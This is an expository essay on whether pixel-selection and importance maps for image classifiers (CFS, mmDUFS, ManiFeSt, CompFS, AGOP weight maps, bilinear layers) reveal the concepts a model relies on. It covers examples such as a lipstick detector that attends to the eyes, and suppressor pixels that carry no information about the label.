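In a simplified example without the grass, pixel A has ink in every digit and pixel B has ink in five of the ten digits. Pixel A separates target from background images perfectly, while pixel B is right 75% of the time, because half of the digits leave it as dark as the background does. Pixel A doesn't help identify which digit is shown, so a guess is still right only 10% of the time. Pixel B narrows the choice to five digits, which raises that to 20%. A classifier trained to separate target from background will therefore favor pixel A, and once it detects the digits reliably, it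 gains nothing from using pixels elsewhere in the digit area. This fits the clusters in the table. A pixel outside the digit can also help such a classifier cancel out the grass.

Weinberger and colleagues found the same pattern in gene measurements from mouse intestinal cells. The target cells had been exposed to either *Salmonella* or a parasitic worm. The genes that only stochastic gates selected differed between exposed and healthy cells but showed no other notable pattern, while the genes that only CFS selected differed clearly between the two infections.

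### A shared 3 beside a 0 or an 8

The experiments in *Multi-modal Differentiable Unsupervised Feature Selection* (Yang, Lindenbaum and colleagues, 2023) show a fuller shape. The paper's method, mmDUFS, needs two sets of measurements, called modalities, of the same samples. It can select the features that capture structure shared by both modalities, or those that capture structure found in only one.

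For the digit test, Yang and colleagues took one image each of a 0, a 3 and an 8, and made 500 randomly rescaled copies of each. Modality X shows a 0 beside a 3, and modality Y shows the same 3 beside an 8, so every image is 28 by 56 pixels. Within a sample, the 3 is the same size in both modalities, while the sizes of the 0 and the 8 are unrelated.

mmDUFS first builds a matrix for each modality, L_x and L_y, that records how similar every pair of samples looks. It then combines them into an operator, a new matrix that emphasises some similarities and suppresses others:

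Shared: P = L_x L_y + L_y L_x
Specific to X: Q_x = (L_y + cI)⁻¹ L_x (L_y + cI)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix and c is a small constant. In an idealised case, a pattern of similarity has weight 1 in a modality that contains it and 0 in one that doesn't. The pattern due to the size of the 3 then gets 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2 in P, and the pattern due to the size of the 0 gets 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0. In Q_x, each pattern's weight in X is divided by (its weight in Y + c)². With c = 0.001, the value used for the digits, the 3's pattern has a weight of about 1 and the 0's pattern has a weight of 1,000,000.

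A pixel scores highly under an operator if its brightness changes little between samples that are similar according to the operator. Gates remove low-scoring pixels, and mmDUFS recomputes the similarities from the remaining pixels as training continues.

According to Yang and colleagues, the pixels selected with the shared operator outline the 3 well in both modalities, and those selected with the specific operators outline the 0 and the 8. They also filmed three rotating dolls with two cameras. A toy dog appears in both videos, a Yoda only in the first, and a rabbit only in the second. Across 4,050 frames, the shared operator marked the dog's shape clearly in both videos.

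They scored the selections with F1, which is 1 if a method selects exactly the known pixels and 0 if it selects none of them. In the digit test every method had to select the correct number of pixels, so a score of 0.709 means that 70.9% of its pixels were right. These are the scores for the shared digit and the shared doll:

| Method | Digits, X | Digits, Y | Dolls, video 1 | Dolls, video 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
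| Join the pixels of both modalities | 0.355 | 0.483 | 0.239 | 0.382 |
| Add the similarity matrices | 0.529 | 0.622 | 0.545 | 0.687 |
| Multiply the similarity matrices | 0.529 | 0.622 | 0.545 | 0.687 |
| mmDUFS | 0.709 | 0.816 | 0.716 | 0.803 |

For the unshared objects, mmDUFS scored 0.806 on the 0, 0.883 on the 8, 0.886 on the Yoda and 0.745 on the rabbit.

For shared structure, mmDUFS improves on multiplication through its gates, which repeatedly remove noisy pixels. Under multiplication, a pixel with brightness values f scores fᵀL_xL_yf. Because both matrices are symmetric, fᵀL_yL_xf is the same number, so P doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged.

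The digit outlines are less impressive than they look. The "known" pixels used for scoring are the 25% with the highest standard deviation, so they are themselves a kind of variance map. Yang and colleagues also added random noise to the other pixels before training, then rescaled all pixels to equal variance, which already separated the digits from their surroundings. But this preparation can't explain why the shared operator selected the 3 over the 0, which is the main thing the experiment tests. The doll videos are better evidence for the shapes, because the researchers added much less noise to them and applied it to every pixel alike.

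### The gap at the top of the 4

The concept in the next experiment is a difference between two classes. Cohen, Shnitzer and colleagues (2022), in *ManiFeSt*, compare 1,500 images of a 4 with 1,500 of a 9, using the labels. Their method makes one matrix per digit, with an entry for every pair of pixels:

K[i, j] = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / 2σ²)

Here x_i holds the brightness of pixel i in all 1,500 images of that digit, and σ sets the scale. The entry is close to 1 if the two pixels are nearly always equally bright. ManiFeSt then compares the two matrices using a form of subtraction suited to their geometry.

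The difference matrix can be split into patterns (eigenvectors), each of which gives every pixel a value and can be drawn as an image. If a pattern occurs in both original matrices with strengths λ₁ and λ₂, its strength in the difference matrix is

½ √(λ₁λ₂) × (log λ₁ − log λ₂)

Strengths of 4 and 4 give 0, while 8 and 2 give about 2.8. Strengths of 0.08 and 0.02 have the same ratio but give only 0.028. A pattern therefore counts if it is strong overall and clearly stronger in one digit. A pixel's final score is the sum of its squared values in all the patterns, each multiplied by the pattern's absolute strength.

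Cohen and colleagues drew both the leading patterns and the final scores. For the digits 4 and 9, the leading patterns of the difference matrix marked the gap at the top of the 4, the different tilt of the digits' legs, and the contrast between the 4's square top and the 9's round one. Patterns from a matrix halfway between the two digits showed their shared background and general structure. For trousers and shirts from Fashion-MNIST, the difference patterns marked the space between the trouser legs, the gap between the shirt's sleeves, and the collar.

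These are nameable parts, and a person would look at them to tell a 4 from a 9. A high score at the top means that something differs there, but the same bright patch could be called "the gap in the 4" or "the stroke that closes the 9". The reader chooses between these names using knowledge of the digits.

A high score also doesn't guarantee that the pixel itself differs between the classes. Cohen and colleagues show this with 500 samples of 20 random yes-or-no features, where the label equals feature 1. ManiFeSt failed to find feature 1. When they fixed feature 5 at zero, feature 1 scored highly, but so did feature 5, which carries no information. About half of the samples have each label, so the squared distance between feature 1 and a random feature is about 125 in either class, which leaves ManiFeSt no difference to detect. The squared distance between feature 1 and the constant zero is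 about 250 in one class and 0 in the other, and this difference raises the scores of both features. MNIST has many pixels that are black in nearly every image, so parts of a ManiFeSt map could be bright for the same reason.

Simpler methods may also be enough for this pair of digits. Gisette is a benchmark that maps 4s and 9s into 5,000 features, half of them irrelevant. The best accuracy on it was 98.64% with features selected by ManiFeSt and 98.66% with features selected by a t-test, which compares each feature's average in the two classes. The map does agree with visible differences between the digits, but subtracting the average 9 from the average 4 would probably show the gap too.

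### Four groups without a readable concept

CompFS, the method of Imrie and colleagues, also divides pixels by role, but without being given the roles in advance. It trains several small networks side by side, each with its own gates. Each network is trained to predict the label from as few pixels as possible, and a penalty discourages two networks from selecting the same ones. A final layer adds their outputs to make a joint prediction.

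On MNIST, Imrie and colleagues used four networks and kept the top 15 pixels of each. Only two pixels were shared, which left 58 in total. They then trained new classifiers on the selected pixels:

| Pixels | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 15 | 78% |
| Group 2 | 15 | 74% |
| Group 3 | 15 | 72% |
| Group 4 | 15 | 81% |
| All four groups | 58 | 95% |
| Stochastic gates | 46 | 95% |
| Concrete autoencoder | 45 | 95% |

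The groups contain different information, since predictions from all of them together are far more accurate than predictions from any one alone. The errors also differ, with group 2 less accurate on 4s and 5s, and group 3 on 2s, 3s and 8s. The pictures show much less about how the groups differ. Imrie and colleagues write that all the pixels are central and fairly spread out, and that the groups seem to have a "slightly different focus", group 3 in particular. They do not name a stroke, loop or other part for any group.

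A better picture may not have been possible. Nobody knows the correct grouping of MNIST pixels, or whether there is one, so nobody can score these groups as Yang and colleagues scored theirs. The groups' differing errors are weak evidence that they capture distinct concepts, because four random sets of 15 central pixels would probably also fail on different digits. Comparing the groups with random sets would show how much of the variation in errors is due to CompFS.

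Tests on artificial data suggest that correlation between features is a further obstacle. Imrie and colleagues measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well CompFS recovered known groups. With the rule that pairs features 1 and 2, and 3 and 4, it scored 0.90 and selected no wrong features. When they used an equivalent rule on data where features came in strongly correlated sets of three, the score fell to 0.47 and about 52% of the selected features were wrong. Neighbouring pixels in an image are correlated in much the same way.

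A selection can be useful even when its picture is unreadable, as the 95% for the combined groups shows. *DeepJIVE* (2025) makes a similar point about feature extraction. The method splits data into a shared part and individual parts, and MNIST digits rebuilt from only one part can look like nonsense even when the variables behind them work well in other tasks.

*Unsupervised Feature Selection Through Group Discovery* (2025) describes a method that learns groups of features without labels. One of its training terms rewards placing closely related features in the same group. On images, this would favour patches of neighbouring pixels, so the pictures would look tidier whether or not a patch matched a concept.

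### Why some of the pictures are readable

The number of classes explains much of the difference between ManiFeSt's map and the CompFS groups. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025) provides a nearly controlled test of this by applying one method, ActSpec, to pairs of digits and then to all ten. For 0 against 8, the most important pixels formed the bar inside the 8. For 1 against 7, they marked the top bar of the 7 and its width or angle. With all ten digits, the important pixels for each digit traced only its general outline. The paper's explanation is that a top bar no longer identifies a 7 when other digits have one too.

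In the ten-digit version of the task, each CompFS group of 15 pixels has to help distinguish all 45 pairs of digits. A pixel that separates 4 from 9 may be less useful than one that helps a little with many pairs, so the best set is scattered across the digit area. Tan and colleagues also illustrated their selection method with pairs, using 5s against 6s and T-shirts against sneakers.

A fixed position also helps. All 500 of the 3s in the mmDUFS test are copies of one handwritten 3, and each doll turns on the spot in front of a fixed camera. Their outlines therefore fall on much the same pixels in every image. The digits in Grassy MNIST come from many writers and ten classes. They mainly have their location in common, and the CFS mask shows that location.

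The number of selected pixels also limits what the picture can show. The answer key for mmDUFS contains a quarter of all pixels, enough to draw a solid shape, while CFS had 20 pixels and each CompFS group had 15. But more pixels would not necessarily have turned the CompFS groups into concepts. *Quantifying and testing dependence to categorical variables* (2025) selects 96 pixels for all ten digits. A classifier reached 97.9% accuracy with them, against 98.0% with every pixel, and people can recognise most digits when only those pixels are visible. The digit shapes again come from the sample images, because the same pixels are used for all ten digits and plotting them alone does not show any one digit.

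## Can the picture show which concept a trained classifier relies on?

A picture can also show which pixels a trained classifier's output depends on, whereas the methods so far have mostly picked pixels for a new task, such as rebuilding a digit. The glasses map by Radhakrishnan and colleagues is one example, and they made similar maps for lipstick and other properties of faces. They also tested the approach on images with planted concepts, and for the lipstick network they changed the pixels and measured the effect.

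Their networks are fully connected, so every unit in the first layer takes a weighted sum of all the pixels. *Science* published a later version of the work as *Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks and backpropagation-free machine learning models* (Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2024).

### Two scores for one pixel

The weights of the first layer form a matrix W₁, with one row for each unit and one column for each raw-pixel feature. Multiplying W₁ by its own transpose gives W₁ᵀW₁, which has a row and a column for every feature. Its diagonal entry for pixel j is

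(W₁ᵀW₁)_jj = Σ_k w_kj²

where w_kj is the weight from pixel j to unit k. If a pixel feeds three units with weights 3, −4 and 0, its score is 9 + 16 + 0 = 25. A high score means that the first layer passes on the pixel's value strongly, whatever the later layers do with it.

The average gradient outer product (AGOP) describes the whole network. For a network f with one output and n images x₁ to x_n, it is

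AGOP = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

where ∇f(xᵢ) lists the slopes of the output with respect to every pixel of image i. The diagonal entry for pixel j is the average of its squared slope. If brightening a pixel slightly raises the output at a rate of 2 in half of the images and lowers it at the same rate in the other half, the average slope is 0 but the score is 4. The pixel matters in every image, and the map shows that it matters but not in which direction.

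Placing each entry of either diagonal at its pixel's position in the image produces an importance map. The map leaves out the off-diagonal entries, which describe pairs of pixels. Instead of this map, Radhakrishnan and colleagues sometimes plot the matrix's top eigenvector, which is its strongest single pattern.

### How closely the two maps agree

Radhakrishnan and colleagues propose that in a trained network W₁ᵀW₁ is proportional to the AGOP. They call this the Deep Neural Feature Ansatz (an ansatz is an assumed form that one then checks). If it holds, the first layer gives the largest weights to the pixels that most affect the output.

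The researchers checked this on five CelebA tasks and on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. The correlation between the two first-layer matrices ranged from 0.952 for house numbers to 0.998 for smiling. The trained matrix correlated below 0.01 with the random matrix from before training, so the agreement developed during training. These networks started with first-layer weights close to zero, and the researchers subtracted the starting weights before comparing. In separate tests on non-image data, larger starting weights lowered the correlation.

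Later work has narrowed the claim. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, report that the journal version uses the square root of the AGOP rather than the AGOP itself, and prove that, under certain training conditions, the correct power for a linear network with L layers is 1/L. If the AGOP contains two patterns with strengths of 100 and 1, their strengths in W₁ᵀW₁ are 10 and 1 in a two-layer network, but about 2.5 and 1 in a five-layer one. The weight map of a deep linear network therefore has less contrast than its AGOP map, which makes weak patterns easier to see.

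Tansley and colleagues also give a nonlinear network for which no power works:

f(x) = max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂)

The two matrices differ off the diagonal here, but on the diagonal each gives the two pixels equal scores, so the maps would still match. But the same function can be written as ½ max(0, 2x₁) + max(0, x₂). This raises the first pixel's weight score from 1 to 4, although the AGOP and the network's output for every image stay the same. So when the two maps differ, the AGOP is the better guide to what the output depends on.

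Adserà, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *FACT*, call the ansatz an "educated guess" and derive an alternative that agrees better with the weights of fully trained networks. It starts from the fact that at the end of training, no small change to a weight reduces the error any further. For a network trained with weight decay, a penalty of strength λ that pulls weights towards zero, this condition gives

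(W₁ᵀW₁)_jj = −(1/nλ) Σᵢ x_ij × ∂ℓᵢ/∂x_ij

where x_ij is the brightness of pixel j in image i and ℓᵢ is the error on that image. A pixel that is black (0) in every image gets a score of zero. A pixel scores highly if it tends to be bright in images where brightening it further would reduce the error.

The squared difference between the two classes' average images might resemble both maps. Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove that after one training step from zero first-layer weights, both matrices are proportional to ssᵀ, where s is the sum of all training images, each multiplied by its label. If the labels are 1 and −1 and the classes have equally many images, each matrix's diagonal is proportional to that squared difference. Suppose one pixel's average brightness is 0.5 with glasses and 0.7 without, while another's is 0.60 and 0.62. The first pixel would be 100 times as bright as the second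 in a map drawn after that step. Training continues long after the first step, so the final map can be quite different. Drawing the squared difference next to the final map would show how much of the glasses shape came from the later steps.

### Glasses, joined images and a planted star

For the glasses map, Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained two networks on the same task. They kept the first layer of one network at its random starting weights and trained every layer of the other. Both networks fitted the training photographs equally well, but the fully trained one made significantly fewer errors on new photographs. Its weight map came to show the shape of a pair of glasses, while the other network's map did not change.

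This comparison shows that the shape came from training rather than from the plotting method. The network with the frozen layer may still have used the glasses, because its later layers could respond more to some pixels than to others. An AGOP map of that network could reveal this, but a map of the frozen weights can't.

In the next experiment, Radhakrishnan and colleagues put two possible concepts in known places by joining CIFAR-10 photographs to MNIST digits. This made 50,000 training images of 32 by 64 pixels. Each class of object had its own digit, so either half of the image could predict the label. The weight map was bright over the digits and dark over the photographs. The correlation between W₁ᵀW₁ and the AGOP was 0.85, lower than for the faces. The researchers interpret the result as an example of simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to use the simplest pattern that predicts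 the label.

Here the picture only has to show which half matters, and it does so clearly. Mismatched pairs would test this directly. If a truck appears next to the digit normally paired with frogs, a network that relies on the digit should predict "frog".

The planted-star experiment used 1,000 photographs, with a gold star on trucks and a black star on planes. The star covered less than 1% of each image, yet the map was bright there and almost nowhere else. Radhakrishnan and colleagues conclude that the network relied only on the star.

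A related experiment tracked the map during training, using 500 planes and only 53 trucks. The network soon classified nearly all of its training images correctly, while its accuracy on test images stayed at about 80%. As training continued, the star became brighter in the map and test accuracy rose to 99.38%. The test images had stars too, so high accuracy on them didn't show that the network had learned to recognise trucks. The map revealed that it was relying on the star.

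In that experiment, a truck's star had red and green at their maximum, and a plane's star had all three colours at zero. If the truck's star was pure yellow, its blue value was also zero, so the star's blue value carried no information about the label. Plotting the three colours separately would then be a stricter test, because the star should appear in the red and green maps but not in the blue one.

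### The lipstick classifier and the eyes

In the best-known result, Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network on 40,000 CelebA faces to detect lipstick. It was right on 90.79% of test faces, but the brightest pixels in the map were around the eyes rather than the mouth.

A bright area in an AGOP map still needs checking, because the AGOP measures slopes and a steep slope can have a small effect. Tansley and colleagues use a function of this kind in a related argument. One version of it is

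f(x) = x₂ + 0.1 cos(100x₁)

The first pixel adds a ripple of at most 0.1 in either direction to the output. The ripple is steep, so the pixel's average squared slope is 50 if its values are spread evenly from −π to π, compared with 1 for the second pixel. The first pixel would therefore be 50 times as bright in an AGOP map, although setting it to a constant would hardly change the output.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues replaced parts of the test faces. When they gave every face the lips of one person, accuracy fell by 3.66 percentage points, to 87.13%. When they replaced the eyes in the same way, using the AGOP map to decide which pixels to change, accuracy fell by 27.22 points, to 63.57%. The eye area therefore affected the classifier's decisions.

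The two drops are hard to compare because the paper doesn't give the size of either area. If the eye area had about 7.4 times as many pixels as the lip area, the loss per replaced pixel would be the same. The selection also favours the eyes, since their outline came from a map of the most influential pixels. A fairer test would replace equal numbers of pixels in the eyes, the lips and a neutral area such as the forehead.

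If half of the test faces wear lipstick, a classifier that used only the replaced pixels would give the same answer for every face and be right 50% of the time. The remaining accuracy was 63.57%, so the rest of the face must still have influenced some decisions. The result also concerns a particular network, which the paper describes inconsistently. It has five hidden layers according to the figure caption, but two hidden layers of five units each according to the methods section. A network as small as the second may well pick up a cruder cue than a larger one would.

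### Which property of the eyes?

As with the network that estimates age, the map shows only a location, and several properties of the eyes could help predict lipstick. People who wear lipstick may also wear mascara or eyeliner. Most people with lipstick in such a collection are probably women, so the network could be using eyebrow shape or other signs of a person's sex. It could also be using lighting, because photographs from formal events could be brighter around the eyes and show more people in make-up.

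Giving every face the eyes of one person changes all of these at once. More selective replacements could separate them:

| Change to the eye area | What stays the same | What a change in the lipstick score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Swap eyes between women with and without eye make-up | Sex, lipstick and lighting | The network uses eye make-up |
| Swap eyes between men and women without make-up | Make-up and lighting | The network uses apparent sex |
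| Keep the eyes but adjust their brightness and contrast | Person and make-up | The network uses lighting |
| Swap eyes between people who match in all three | Sex, make-up and lighting | The network responds to the editing itself |

The last row is a control for the effects of editing. A pasted patch can leave a visible edge or mismatched skin tone, and the network never saw such faces in training. If swaps between matching people also lower the accuracy, some of the 27.22 points may come from the editing rather than the loss of information.

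The experimenter should record the network's output for each face as well as the overall accuracy, because a fall in accuracy does not show which way the answers moved. If adding eye make-up raises the lipstick score of nearly every face, that shows that eye make-up shifts the output towards lipstick.

CelebA has a label for sex, so an experimenter could test the classifier without editing any images by measuring its accuracy on a group of women, half of them with lipstick. A classifier that relied on apparent sex would do little better than chance on this group, but one that relied on eye make-up could still do well, as long as some of the women without lipstick also had no eye make-up.

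### Retraining on 2% of the inputs

Another check tests whether the bright pixels contain enough information for the task. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a new network of the same design from random initial weights, using only the 553 values that scored highest in the original network's weight map. Across several CelebA tasks, the new networks were consistently more accurate than those trained on every value.

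They repeated the test with a different kind of model, the recursive feature machine, and report the exact figures:

| Task | Share of values kept | Accuracy with all values | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 1.42% | 90.92% | 94.06% |
| Moustache | 1.66% | 88.15% | 91.32% |
| Goatee | 3.40% | 89.40% | 91.19% |
| Eyebrows | 1.44% | 74.36% | 78.11% |
| Rosy cheeks | 2.43% | 86.66% | 88.72% |
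| Smiling | 1.76% | 89.62% | 91.24% |

A fixed mask can't produce these gains by giving away the answers, because it leaves the same positions visible in every face, whether or not the person wears glasses. Someone who saw only the mask couldn't tell one face from another and would be right half the time on a balanced test set. Anything the new model learns about a particular face must come from the brightness values at those positions. A method that draws a different mask for each image lacks this protection, because the mask itself could reveal the answer.

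The experiment shows that the selected pixels are sufficient, but other sets might be too. An evenly spaced grid of 553 pixels from the 9,216 positions would have a spacing of about four pixels and form a thumbnail of roughly 24 by 24. Glasses or a smile might well be recognisable at that size. Retraining on such a grid would show how much of the accuracy depends on choosing the brightest pixels in the map.

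Retraining also produces a new model, so its accuracy is evidence about the pixels rather than the original classifier, which the replacement tests examine. A classifier could ignore a group of pixels that would be very useful to a new model, just as the network for joined images largely ignored the photographs.

### Convolutional networks, unaligned images and averages

All these weight maps depend on the first layer having a separate weight for every position. Most image classifiers use convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter across the whole image. In *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks*, Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023) extend the ansatz to such networks by computing the AGOP over small patches. If a filter covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, its matrix has only 27 rows and columns. This matrix can show that the network responds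 to a certain kind of edge, but not that the network relies on the eyes.

An AGOP over whole images can still be computed for a convolutional network, since the calculation only requires gradients. But the images have to line up, as they do for a global mask. If the faces were in random places, the plot for a network that always relied on glasses would be a broad smear.

Even when images aren't closely aligned, the maps can show which area a classifier relies on. Each photograph in SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, may contain several digits, and the task is to name the one in the centre. The maps of Radhakrishnan and colleagues highlight the central area, which is correct and useful because the task depends on location. They can't show how the network distinguishes a 3 from an 8 there.

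Averaging can also hide differences between images, even when they are perfectly aligned. A pixel with a slope of 0.1 in every image scores 0.01, and so does a pixel with a slope of 1 in one image out of a hundred and 0 in the rest. The second pixel could be decisive for a small group of people. If a network used the eyes for half the faces and the chin for the other half, its map would show both areas, as would the map of a network that used both for every face. Separate maps for groups such as faces with and without lipstick would reveal some of these differences.

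### The same maps from recursive feature machines

The AGOP requires only a model with slopes, so Radhakrishnan and colleagues also used it to train models that are not neural networks. A kernel machine predicts the label of a new image from its similarity to the training images. An ordinary kernel machine treats all pixels alike when it measures similarity. A recursive feature machine (RFM) learns how much each pixel should count, in three steps:

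1. It fits a kernel machine with similarity exp(−γ‖x − z‖_M), where x and z are two images, γ is a constant, and the matrix M determines how much each pixel contributes to the distance. At the start, all pixels count equally.
2. It computes the AGOP of the fitted model and uses it as the new M.
3. It repeats both steps, so differences at influential pixels count for more in the next round.

On 12 CelebA tasks, the top eigenvector of the RFM's matrix had a correlation of at least 0.995 with that of the network's W₁ᵀW₁. An RFM trained to detect lipstick also relied on the eyes. Replacing the eyes lowered its accuracy by 39.06 points, compared with 6.02 for replacing the lips.

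The repetition makes it less likely that the lipstick result was an accident of one training run. It also suggests that the maps reflect the photographs as much as the network, since two very different learners produced almost the same picture. Maps this similar reveal little about what distinguishes one classifier from another.

*Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (Cheng, Kiani and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified RFM that makes linear predictions. With unlimited data, the model's first update finds exactly the directions that matter for the task, and later updates only change their weights. With n training examples and d inputs per example, the error in the learned matrix shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), so four times as many examples halve it. The proof assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Neighbouring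 pixels in a face are strongly correlated, so the guarantee doesn't cover maps like the ones above.

In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) train RFMs on the internal activations of language models, rather than pixels, to detect concepts such as harmful content. The top eigenvector of the AGOP is then a direction among activations, which have no positions on an image grid, so it can't be plotted as a recognisable picture. Instead, the researchers add the direction to the model's activations and check whether its text changes as expected. This intervention serves a similar purpose to replacing the eyes.

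### Drawing the weights of bilinear layers

Some networks have a structure that allows a more complete picture. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, trained image classifiers with a bilinear layer, which computes two weighted sums of its inputs for each unit and multiplies them. With no other nonlinear step, the score for a class such as "5" can be written exactly as

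score = xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ (vᵢᵀx)²

where x is the image and Q is a matrix that the weights determine. Each eigenvector vᵢ is a pattern of positive and negative pixel weights, and the eigenvalue λᵢ determines how strongly a match with that pattern raises or lowers the score. The patterns can be drawn on the image grid without using any data.

Each pattern contributes λᵢ(vᵢᵀx)², so its overall sign is arbitrary. An image with ink only in the positive area might give vᵢᵀx = 3, and one with ink only in the negative area might give −3, but the contribution is 9λᵢ in both cases. An image with ink in both areas gives 3 − 3 = 0. A reader who takes the two colours to mean "ink here" and "no ink there" will therefore misread some patterns.

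Pearce and colleagues found that only a few of the 512 eigenvalues were large for MNIST. The two strongest positive patterns for the digit 5 responded to its top stroke at different positions, and the next two responded to its bottom part. One type of negative pattern responded to an upward curve at the top right, which is evidence against a 5. On Fashion-MNIST, the patterns marked edges such as the gap between trouser legs. The top patterns were similar across training runs, scoring 0.8 to 0.9 on a scale where 1 means identical.

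In the strongest test, the correct answer was known because the classifier had been trained to return "true" for images that closely resembled one particular handwritten 1, or the same image with black and white reversed. The decomposition gave one large eigenvalue, whose pattern matched the target digit. This pattern also accounted for the reversed image, because a strong negative match counts as much as a positive one. The patterns with smaller eigenvalues seemed to fit quirks of the training images, and they disappeared with stronger regularisation.

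This example also shows that an AGOP map can leave out the sign of a pixel's weight. The gradient of xᵀQx is 2Qx, so if Q has a single pattern v, the AGOP score of pixel j is proportional to v_j². The positive ink of the 1 and the negative area around it would both look bright, so the outline could be hard to see.

A picture that looks wrong can still show correctly what the network relies on. When Pearce and colleagues trained a network on plain MNIST images, some of the patterns emphasised scattered pixels near the border. Each of these pixels was active in fewer than 1% of the images, but adding a disturbance made only from them to test digits caused many misclassifications, so the network did depend on the border. Adding random noise to the training images made the patterns look more like digits because training then produced a different network.

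Conversely, a recognisable pattern in the weights may not be the one that most effectively changes the network's answer. In a network trained with noise, one pattern resembled a 3. The researchers computed the change to an image that would activate this pattern without activating the other main patterns. That change did not look like a 3, yet it made the network misclassify digits as 3s more often than randomly rearranged versions of it did.

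*Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), an earlier paper on the method, notes that the method works only for bilinear layers, so other networks would first need to be retrained with them. It also reports signs that one MNIST pattern can combine different orientations of a digit in its positive and negative parts. Pearce and colleagues likewise warn that a pattern is not guaranteed to have a single meaning. In deeper networks, the input to a bilinear layer is usually not the pixels themselves, so its patterns can't be plotted as images as directly.

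## What follows from a pixel's being chosen or left out?

A selection method can choose a pixel that has no statistical connection with the label, and it can leave out a pixel that is exactly as informative as a neighbour it kept. A selection mask is therefore not a reliable guide to which pixels carry the concept and which are irrelevant.

### A chosen pixel that carries only noise

Suppose a classifier has to tell whether an object is present (z = 1) or absent (z = −1). One pixel lies where the object would be, and another lies on the background beside it. The lighting η varies from photograph to photograph and adds the same amount to both:

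x₁ = z + η
x₂ = η

The background pixel x₂ is independent of the label, so a classifier that sees only x₂ can do no better than guess. But x₁ − x₂ = z, so a classifier with weights of 1 and −1 is always right. If the object is absent and η is 3, for example, the pixels are 2 and 3, and the difference is −1. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable, and in an image it is a suppressor pixel. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) also gives the example of lighting, which a model can infer from the background and use to correct the brightness of the object.

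Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analysed a version in which the two pixels share only part of their noise. Here x₁ = z + η₁ and x₂ = η₂, where the noise terms are normally distributed with variances s₁² and s₂² and correlation c. The best linear classifier, with its weights scaled to length 1, has

w₁ = α and w₂ = −αcs₁/s₂, where α = 1/√(1 + (cs₁/s₂)²)

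With s₁² = 0.8, s₂² = 0.5 and c = 0.8, the weights are about 0.703 and −0.711, and their squares are 0.494 and 0.506. For a linear model, a map of squared weights is also its AGOP map. Here, the uninformative pixel (the suppressor) is slightly brighter in that map than the pixel on the object, so a stricter cut-off would remove the pixel on the object first. The ratio of the weights' magnitudes is cs₁/s₂, so if s₁ were 2.5 times s₂, the suppressor's weight would be twice as large in magnitude as the other pixel's.

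In this example, adding the suppressor pixel to x₁ raises the classifier's accuracy from 86.8% to 96.9%.

Selecting pixels for accuracy can also favor the suppressor. If we add a third pixel, x₃ = z plus independent noise of variance 0.8, it is as good as x₁ when used alone. The pair x₁ and x₃ gives an accuracy of 94.3%, less than x₁ with the suppressor. A method that selects two pixels to maximize accuracy should therefore keep x₂, which carries no information about the object, and drop x₃, which does. Yasuda and colleagues criticize simpler attention-based methods because they can miss features that help only in combination with others. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) warn in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that although a model with few non-zero weights is easier to inspect, any of those weights may still belong to a suppressor.

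### Weights and activation patterns

In 2014, Stefan Haufe and his co-authors proposed a remedy for linear models of brain-imaging data. They plot each pixel's covariance with the model's output, which describes how the pixel's brightness changes as the output changes, and call the result an activation pattern. This replaces a plot of the model's weights, which describe how to combine the pixels to recover z.

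For the two-pixel example, the calculation needs the variances and the covariance of the pixels. The label adds 1 to the variance of x₁, so that variance is 1 + s₁². The variance of x₂ is s₂², and the covariance between them is cs₁s₂. The two entries of the pattern are then

a₁ = w₁(1 + s₁²) + w₂cs₁s₂ = α(1 + s₁² − c²s₁²) = α(1 + s₁²(1 − c²)) ≈ 0.905
a₂ = w₁cs₁s₂ + w₂s₂² = αcs₁s₂ − αcs₁s₂ = 0

The second entry is exactly zero for any noise levels and any correlation. For the first entry, Wilming and colleagues print αs₁²(1 − c²), or about 0.202, which uses only the noise covariance and omits the variance that the label adds. The slip doesn't affect the zero, but it would matter in a map. As c approaches 1, the classifier becomes perfect, but the printed formula gives the only informative pixel a value approaching zero, while the full formula gives α.

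For the best linear classifier on data like these, the activation pattern is proportional to the difference between the two class averages. Here the averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the pattern's second entry is zero. A reader could get the same activation map, up to scale, by subtracting one average image from the other. The map provides more information when the classifier is not the best one. With weights of 1 and −0.5, the pattern is about 1.55 and 0.26. The suppressor's entry is no longer zero because the classifier has removed only part of the noise, and its output still varies with the rest. Penalties that shrink weights, such as the lasso's, can produce such a classifier.

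### Deleting and permuting pixels

An obvious check on a bright pixel is to remove it and see whether the classifier gets worse. This check credits suppressors too. In the two-pixel example, the average squared difference between the label and the classifier's output is 0.231. Deleting x₂, by setting its weight to zero, raises that error by

α²c²s₁² ≈ 0.253

Permuting a pixel shuffles its values among the images, which keeps its range but breaks its link with everything else. The error then rises by twice as much for x₂, because the shuffled pixel no longer cancels the old noise and adds new noise.

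| Measure | x₁ (object) | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Squared weight | 0.494 | 0.506 |
| Activation pattern | 0.905 | 0 |
| Rise in error after deletion | 1.022 | 0.253 |
| Rise in error after permutation | 1.912 | 0.506 |

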